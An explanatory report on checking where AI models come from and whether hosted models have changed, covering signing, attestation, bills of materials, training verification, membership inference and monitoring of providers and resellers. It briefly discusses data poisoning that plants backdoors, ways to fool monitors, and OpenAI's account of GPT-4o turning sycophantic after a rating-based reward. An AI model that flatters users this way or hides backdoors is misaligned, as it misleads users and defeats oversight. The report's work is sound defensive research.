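Google has tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This takes no effort from the uploader, but the signature cannot reveal a change that the site makes before signing.

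The best measurement of signing on Hugging Face, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024), predates OMS. It examined 2.02 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2023. Uploaders had signed about 1,240 of them, and only 296 of those signatures were valid, about one valid signature for every 6,800 commits. Each signature covers a set of changes, not the whole model, so even a valid one gives a buyer less assurance than an OMS signature would.

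Judging by the other registries in the study, a signature requirement from Hugging Face would probably raise these numbers more than another warning would. Maven Central, a library of Java software, requires signatures. In 2023, 97.1% of its files had one, though only 72.9% of those signatures were valid. On Docker Hub, which distributes packaged software and has its own signing tool, only 1% of versions had signatures, but all of those signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no effect on signing from well-known attacks or new government guidance. The study covers only four registries, so other differences between them may matter.

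A signature protects only people who check it. OpenSSF recommends checking when a model reaches a repository, when someone deploys it, and when it becomes the starting point for another model. Neither Nvidia's announcement nor the Kaggle case study reports how often users check signatures.

### Signed accounts of how a model was made

A basic signature identifies a file and its publisher. A build attestation is a signed statement about how the file was made. In CoSAI's scheme, it states that someone made a model using a certain process and certain inputs. The idea comes from ordinary software, where producers use SLSA, a set of industry guidelines, to help secure their supply chains.

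M42's overview table gives an ambiguous name for the base model, but the hospital could use a build attestation to find out whether M42 started from Llama 3 8B or the Instruct version. The two have different weights and therefore different hashes. If the attestation included the hashes of the starting files, the hospital could compare them with Meta's.

M42 could still sign a false statement. The check is stronger if the computing service that runs the training produces the attestation, because a dishonest developer would then have to corrupt that service too. Otherwise, CoSAI relies on reputation. Customers decide whose claims to believe and can trust a signer less in future, but only if someone discovers that one of its claims was false.

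*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a position paper, proposes a gate that admits a model to an organisation's systems only after checking such claims. It sets out how to evaluate the gate but leaves the full evaluation to later work. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is still no efficient way to cryptographically tie signed statements about training data to the resulting models.

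### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, a company can search these lists to see which of its products contain it. A version for AI would let a hospital check whether any of its models were made from a parent model with a known backdoor.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX, one of two widely used formats for component lists, to cover models and datasets. They considered 103 possible fields and settled on 20 for models and 18 for datasets. (The paper gives the total as 36, so it may count two fields only once.) The model fields cover versions, licences, training data, settings and known limitations. The dataset fields cover the data's origin, collection and processing, and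 whether it contains sensitive information. The group made only five model fields and six dataset fields compulsory because it wanted people to use the format.

The other format, CycloneDX, has an "ancestors" field for parent models and a "datasets" field for training data. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* illustrates both with an invented speech model. The example gives the parent's name and version and a web address for the dataset, but no hash of either, although the format allows hashes. A list written this way could repeat M42's "Llama3-8B" without identifying the exact file. The owner of the web address could also change the dataset, and the list would still look correct.

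In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how complete such lists would be by running an automatic generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The generator filled in the lists from the models' public pages.

| Information | Share of lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.7% |
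| Training datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, less than eight points above the lowest score of 46.6. The minimum is this high because every list gets credit for fields such as its own serial number and the model's name. The 269 models with the top score, 68.7, included many quantized copies, so a high score does not show that the publisher trained the model or knows much about it.

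The generator probably caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in all 97,940 lists, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had written about either. Erfan and colleagues also did not count the parent model as a field, so the score does not measure how often a list would record a model's ancestry.

The dataset figure also depends on which models researchers examine. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, in which 14% disclosed their training datasets. Erfan and colleagues left out rarely downloaded models, which may have less documentation. Both figures include any model whose publisher names at least one training dataset, even though the publisher may have used others.

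The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published minimum contents for AI bills of materials, in addition to those for ordinary software. The guidance is voluntary (Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026), and ANSSI expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### Tying a reply to particular weights

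The hospital can't hash the files behind a hosted chatbot because it never receives them, but hardware attestation offers another way to check. Some processors contain a secret key installed by the manufacturer and can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program as it starts and signs the hash.

Suppose the program hashes the model's weights when it loads them, then signs every reply along with that hash. The hospital could check the processor's signature, confirm that the expected program was running, and compare the weights' hash with the one M42 published. A match would show that the reply came from the published weights. If the host had swapped in a 4-bit copy, the hashes would differ.

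In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the GPU's protected mode slowed language models by less than 7% for most typical requests. Most of the slowdown came from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU. There was almost no slowdown for large models and long texts. These figures exclude the work of writing the program and having someone inspect it. The inspection is necessary because a faulty program could sign the wrong hash.

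The scheme also depends on the key staying secret. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. They could then fake attestations, including those for Nvidia's protected mode. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the hosting company has. Hardware attestation therefore protects better against a careless host, or one hacked remotely, than against one determined to cheat.

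Trainers can use similar hardware to provide evidence of how they trained a model. Erfan and colleagues mention AICert, a system that ties a model's training settings and the hashes of its datasets to a proof from the hardware. This would stop a trainer from claiming to have used one dataset after using another, as long as the hardware was not compromised.

### Where training data comes from

A correct hash of a dataset identifies its contents but not who wrote them or the terms on which they can be used. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence. Where a site did give one, it was wrong more than half the time. A model developer could copy a wrong licence from the site into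 a bill of materials in good faith and sign it, and the signature would still be valid.

Restrictions also disappear when someone builds a new dataset from older ones. A follow-up by the same initiative, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that forbid commercial use. The audit can't settle whether a source's terms legally bind someone who trains on a copy, but a developer who read only the dataset's licence wouldn't know about those terms. Model licences loosen in a similar way from a parent model to the models derived from it.

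Permission to use web data can also change after the data is collected. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), another of the initiative's audits, examined about 14,000 websites whose text appears in common training datasets. In one year, sites told crawlers to stay away from more than 5% of the text in C4, a large public collection, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. A useful record of web data therefore needs the collection date as well as the web address.

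All three audits cover public datasets. When a developer keeps a model's training data secret, outsiders need some way to test the developer's claims.

### Re-running parts of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose such a test, called proof-of-training-data, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The trainer keeps a transcript containing the data in the order of use, the training code and settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The trainer gives the verifier hashes of all this, so that later changes can be detected. The verifier then picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the resulting weights with the trainer's.

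Suppose the transcript has 10,000 stretches and the trainer lied about the data in 500 of them. If the verifier re-runs 60 stretches at random, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

and the work is only 0.6% of the original training. If the trainer lied about a single stretch, though, the same check would include it only 0.6% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching that lie, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the training.

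Choi and colleagues add a test that takes less compute and detects data the trainer declared but never used. A model is briefly better at predicting examples it has just been trained on, so the verifier can measure its error on the declared examples at nearby checkpoints and look for this improvement. If a trainer claimed to have included a large safety dataset but left it out, the improvement would be missing. The test requires running the model on a sample of the data but no further training.

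The trainer must also commit in advance to the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise it could try many orders and keep one that had a hidden effect. This commitment also makes it harder to conceal a parent model. If a company claimed to have trained from scratch but had started from someone else's weights, the first checkpoint would not match the weights the seed produces.

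In experiments, these checks detected a wide range of false transcripts, including every attack known from earlier work on proving that training took place. They are weakest against small additions to the training data. Different graphics chips round numbers slightly differently, so re-running honest training doesn't reproduce the next checkpoint exactly, and the verifier has to accept small discrepancies. A trainer could try to hide a few extra examples within that margin, and the poisoning experiments described earlier needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor. The checks also wouldn't flag poisoned documents that the trainer declared as part of an ordinary web collection.

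Later work has tried to remove the margin. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models at higher precision than they needed and recorded how the computer rounded close cases. A verifier with a different type of Nvidia chip could then reproduce the weights exactly. They showed this on three types of chip, but the largest model had only 117 million weights.

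The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which many companies would refuse. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by showing that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues produced one that takes 130 milliseconds to check. But generating it took 15 minutes for each training step of an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and the M42 model is 800 times larger than the image model.

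The checkpoints also take up a lot of storage. Each checkpoint of an eight-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 10,000 of them would fill 160 terabytes, not counting the extra numbers that training software needs to resume. Saving fewer checkpoints would reduce the storage needed, but each stretch of training between them would take longer to re-run. A trainer who kept no transcript can't produce an honest one afterwards.

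### What membership inference can't prove

Without a transcript, an outsider can only test the finished model. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. Suppose a hospital suspects that a company trained a model on its published treatment guidelines. If the model predicts the guidelines unusually well, that might be a sign that it was trained on them.

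Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several tests for whether a given document was in a model's training data. On models with up to 12 billion weights, the tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Large models are trained on so much text, and on most of it so few times, that any one document leaves little trace. Some apparent successes in earlier studies came from comparing older training documents with newer unseen ones, so the tests may have detected the documents' dates rather than whether the model had trained on them.

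Stronger tests need far more computation. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it. Their tests did clearly better than guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Convincing evidence needs a known false-alarm rate. The hospital would need to know how well the same model would have predicted the guidelines if it had never seen them. The only direct way to find out is to repeat the training without the guidelines, which the hospital can't do. It could instead compare the model's predictions on its own guidelines with those on guidelines the model certainly hasn't seen,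 but the unseen guidelines would probably be newer or come from elsewhere, and the model might predict them worse for that reason alone.

An earlier method, dataset inference, compares the model's error on a developer's training data with its error on a similar set that the developer held back. The comparison is fair if the developer chose the held-back set at random. But *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this set has to stay private. Once it is public, a suspect can train on it too and remove the difference. The developer therefore can't publish its evidence without spoiling the test for future use.

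Zhang and colleagues accept word-for-word recitation of a long, distinctive passage as evidence, because a model that does this was almost certainly trained on the passage. The hospital could also create evidence they would accept by picking one of 1,000 random strings and hiding it in the guidelines before publishing them. If a model later assigned that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the p-value would be 0.001, because a model that had not been trained on the guidelines would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the hidden string first. Neither method works for ordinary text published years ago without a marker.

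### Training order as evidence

Many developers shuffle their training data, and the resulting random order can play the same role as the hidden string. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the fact that language models memorize recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model descends from a developer's model, it should assign slightly higher probability to examples that came later in the developer's training order. If it is independent, its predictions should be unrelated to that order, because the order is random.

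The developer measures how likely the suspect finds each of n examples, ranks them, and correlates that ranking with their position in the training run. For an independent model, a correlation of ρ gives a score of roughly

t = ρ√n

which behaves like an ordinary test statistic and gives an exact p-value. The correlations in these experiments were tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, t is 1 and the p-value is about 0.16, which is no evidence at all. With a million examples, t is 10 and the p-value is below 10⁻²².

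Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting the predictions of a model known to be independent removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested about 40 public derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training order is known. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The three weakest results came from small models that had become much worse at predicting the original training text, so the trace of training order may fade only when fine-tuning seriously damages the model. One OLMo model trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after its first pass through the data, and the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

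The test also revealed an apparent error in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely studied model. According to the documentation, the model trained on a version of its dataset without duplicates, but its predictions followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A signature on the documentation would have verified despite this discrepancy. The test shows that the model learned from the version with duplicates, in that version's order, but it can't rule out other training data.

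The developer can run the test without downloading the suspect model. The test works best when a service reveals token probabilities, but rough estimates from its replies were enough in one experiment. If the developer has only text from the suspect, such as social media posts, the simplest version needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version retrains the last part of the developer's model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained copies. For OLMo models with seven billion weights, 640 tokens gave a typical p-value of about 0.001, although the results varied widely because there were only two copies for comparison.

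All of this requires knowing the order of the training data, which companies such as Meta don't publish, so Meta could run the test on M42's model but the hospital couldn't. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a harmless part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check its claims.

An outside checker would still need to know that the order was genuine. A dishonest accuser could sort the examples by the probability the suspect model assigns them and claim that this was the training order, which would produce a tiny p-value against an innocent company. A developer could rule this out with almost no effort by putting a hash of the order in a public log before training starts.

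## Outside measurements of hosted models over time

A hospital that uses a hosted chatbot has neither the weights nor a training record, so it can't use most of the checks described so far. It can still send prompts, save the replies, and compare them with replies from another date or another provider.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number is prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the first version of the paper reported that GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 500 such questions correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and these results seemed to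 confirm it.

But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime as well, while the June version called nearly everything composite. The model's default guess had changed from "prime" to "composite", but there was no sign that either version could test for primes.

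Chen and colleagues then revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the expanded set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which explains its score near 50%.

The 84% score alone can't show whether the March version was doing real arithmetic or applying a last-digit rule. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 from their composites, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a rule, and Chen and colleagues found its logic mostly sound when they read its working on eight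 numbers.

The change in behaviour is much clearer. When told to reason step by step, the March GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which a given prompt may or may not bring out, from its behaviour, which routine fine-tuning can change cheaply. They add that the distinction does little to help a company whose product depends on the old behaviour. For example, the June GPT-4 added text around its code, so software that ran its replies directly could break even if the code was right.

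OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the study doesn't show a silent update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes later work that comes closer to showing one. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

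A hosted model's behavior may change even when the customer pins a snapshot. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports changes between June and August in a model pinned to a fixed version. The model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases, and one component of its measured bias halved while a related component stayed the same. A single overall score could have missed the change. The provider may have kept the weights fixed but changed the software around them, which customers cannot pin.

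### Comparing two sets of replies

A chatbot usually samples each token from the model's probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt differently even when the model hasn't changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares collections of replies.

The hospital could use their test to check whether a host is really running M42's published model. It would run the published file on its own computer, collect ten replies to each of 25 prompts, and collect ten more for each from the host. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is, roughly, the share of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two collections is

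D = A + B − 2C

where A is the average similarity among the hospital's own replies, B is the average among the host's, and C is the average between one of each. Suppose A and B are both 0.40 and C is 0.28. Then D is 0.24. If both collections came from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be near zero.

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which relies on shuffling, like the exact lineage test. The tester repeatedly splits the pooled replies to each prompt into two random groups and counts how often the resulting D is at least as large as the observed D.

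In simulations on five open models, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark to the text. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps. It detected fine-tuning even when the training data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages, which fits the theory that a local edit spreads.

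In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one model served by one company, covering nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. They flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. On one task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

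All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. Together AI had said publicly that it used quantization, so either these endpoints ran unquantized models or the test missed the difference.

Equality testing may well miss 8-bit quantization. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power against it stayed below 20% for smaller models and was usually close to 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The paper also reports large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, so some of the 11 flagged endpoints may have been running Meta's weights unaltered.

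### Tracking log-probabilities

Equality testing needs hundreds of replies each time, so running it every hour is expensive. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) needs only one token per request, because it uses the log-probabilities that some services return with the token. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 1 becomes 0.

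Identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities even when the model hasn't changed. A server processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests, and may send successive requests to different chips, which affects how the numbers round. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Services return between 5 and 20 of them.
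2. Repeat this the same number of times in each of two periods.
3. Average each token's log-probability in each period. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
4. Take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

In symbols,

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens seen, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the first and second periods. Here is an invented example with two tokens and three responses a day:

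| Token | First day | Average | Second day | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | −0.50, −0.54, −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.60, −0.64, −0.62 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| "a" | −1.80, −1.84, −1.76 | −1.80 | −1.58, −1.60, −1.62 | −1.60 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20)/2, or 0.15. A permutation test shows how unusual that is by recalculating S for every way of dividing the responses between the two days. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six responses to the first day and the rest to the second. Swapping the third response of each day, for instance, lowers S to 0.07. Only the real assignment and the one that swaps the two days entirely reach 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three responses a day, the p-value can never be lower than this. With ten a day, there are 184,756 assignments, and the p-value can fall to about 0.00001.

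Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark of 290 altered models from five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. The alterations were full fine-tuning, LoRA, random noise and the removal of weights, each at several strengths. They compared their method with equality testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions:

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
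| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap a lot, so the gain in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, but the saving in cost is clear. The costs use GPT-4.1's prices and cover one round of prompts an hour, so comparing ten rounds with ten earlier ones takes 20 hours of data. The method could also reliably detect the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while equality testing needed half the weights to be removed.

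All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA updates. In the smallest model, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. An undetected LoRA update may still be harmful, because the direction of a weight change can matter more than its size.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They flagged a change only when S was both large and far outside the endpoint's usual fluctuations. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

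Some endpoints were monitored for only part of the period. Monitoring totaled 42.8 endpoint-years, with an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the average rate they would have had about six, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because the weights are public and fixed. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which appear to account for the closed models, made up about a quarter of the monitoring time. If closed models had changed as often as open ones, they would have had nine or ten of the changes instead of three. So the open-weight endpoints probably did change more often, though the difference is smaller than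 the raw count suggests.

None of these changes has been confirmed. Of the four providers whose responses the paper describes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Finding out how many of the 37 were real, and how many real changes the strict rule missed, would require the providers' own records.

### Prompts on the border between two replies

Most services don't return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to dozens of model providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, work without them by finding prompts for which the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

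A language model gives each possible token i a score zᵢ and picks it with a probability proportional to

e^(zᵢ/T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that users can often control. Near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose T is 0.001 and two tokens are tied for the highest score. Each appears about half the time. If the provider then fine-tunes the model and one score rises by 0.01, the odds become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. The tester used to see two different replies and now sees one. If the scores had been a full point apart to begin with, the same fine-tuning would have made no visible difference.

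For two tokens, the strength of the signal is

p(1 − p)(d/T)²

where p is the probability of one token and d is how fast the gap between the scores changes as the weights move. At a tie, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the signal grows without limit as T approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, and the signal disappears.

Exact ties between the top tokens' scores should be extremely rare, but computers store scores with limited precision, and fluctuations on a busy server can change which token wins a near-tie. To find prompts that produce these ties or near-ties, Chauvin and colleagues send thousands of very short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. They found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, although some reasoning models required extra tokens.

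To monitor a service, they sample five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference and later sample each three times. On a benchmark of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Equality testing at temperature zero reached only 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

They then checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the log-probability study. The studies used different endpoints and different rules for counting a change, and 23 days is short, so this is weak evidence that changes have become more common.

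Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. Together AI announced the change, so it was not a silent update, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model by name and receiving output from the new one.

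### Resellers

A reseller, which passes its customers' requests on to other companies' models, has a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model altogether, whereas a host that quantizes a model still serves a version of it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates substitution from drift within a single named model. To detect a substitution, a tester needs to compare the reseller's replies with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model, not with the reseller's own past replies.

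In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited 24 endpoints from three of these resellers. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the known model whose replies are closest. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. The tool had a false-alarm rate of 3% in a trial on endpoints whose true model the team knew, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 11 mismatches.

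The tool's results are less convincing on which model replaced the advertised one. At two resellers, the tool matched the model sold as "GPT-5" to GLM-4-9B, a small open model with nine billion weights. But the resold versions scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, and a model that small would be expected to do far worse. The resellers may have sent only some requests to GPT-5, or the tool may have picked the wrong model.

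A correct match doesn't guarantee normal performance either. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on MedQA was about 37% through them, compared with 83.8% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had switched off or limited the model's reasoning to save money. The three resellers' answers agreed with Google's between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time. Such similar rates would be a strange coincidence for three independent businesses, so they may share a supplier, or something in the test may have affected all three in the same way.

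Another audit of live resellers found fewer problems. *KBF* (2026) describes a test based on the limits of each model's knowledge. The test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. In controlled trials, it detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 endpoints serving the advertised model. That sample of 16 is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate high enough to account for several of the seven flagged endpoints.

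*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a cheaper test, which asks a model to pick an item at random from a short list, such as a letter, number or colour. Models pick some items more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with those from the official service. The researchers tried the test on endpoints they controlled, so their results show how well it works, not how often resellers cheat.

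Each question gives its own p-value. A reseller might recognise some of the questions and send only those to the real model, so the method combines the p-values in a way that lets one strong result dominate:

t = average of tan(π(0.5 − p))

Suppose one question gives a p-value of 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5. The first contributes about 3,183 and the others contribute nothing, so t is about 637 and the combined p-value is about 0.0005. An ordinary average of the five p-values would be 0.4, which would hide the evidence from the first question.

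Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one model for another among 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The evidence of substitution was clearly stronger when a model had been swapped than when the advertised model was served, even if the two models came from the same family. For the four advertised models they examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to record the official service's answers.

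### What a detected change can mean

These methods can show that a service's output has changed or differs from a reference, but they don't identify the cause. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its settings. When they added an instruction to answer directly, answer in lower case, choose evenly or reply in a particular format, the test flagged DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time. The test could therefore flag a reseller that had only added a harmless standing instruction, as well as one that had swapped the model.

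New chips or serving software can also trigger a detection. Chauvin and colleagues count these as changes worth disclosing, because they can affect a customer's results. But one of their 37 cases was probably superficial. The tokens' names changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a small edit to the tokenizer.

A bigger statistical difference doesn't always mean a bigger loss of ability. When Gao and colleagues compared providers on a set of coding problems, the distance between two providers' replies explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores. Sometimes both services were nearly always wrong, but in different ways.

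A hosted model's behaviour can change without a monitor detecting it. A provider could shorten its replies at busy times without affecting the first token. It could also recognise a stream of requests containing only "x" and answer them from an unchanged copy of the model. Providers can also change their services in ways that make a check impossible. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there, though they still worked through OpenAI's own service.

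Chauvin argues in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are fine if providers disclose them, so that customers can check their own uses. For the hospital, that check would cost far more than the monitoring. Suppose its chatbot answers about 60% of medical questions correctly and an update lowers that by one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 0.05 significance threshold, the hospital would need about 38,000 questions before the update and another 38,000 after it. Asking the same questions both times would reduce that number, but how much depends on how many answers change between correct and incorrect.

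## Incident reports and audits of what providers disclose

Outside tests can show that a hosted model has changed, but usually only the provider can find out why. A few providers have published accounts of changes that went wrong. These contain details that no outsider could reconstruct, but the provider chose which ones to include.

### Side effects of training rewards

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

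The fault was in the model's weights. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

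OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the tests it did run generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

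A second case was harmless but lasted much longer. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so the word was about 78 times as common in its replies as in all others.

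The habit also spread to replies without that personality, and some of the models' replies containing it ended up in later training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When staff noticed mentions of goblins in that model's replies too, the company added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its coding tool.

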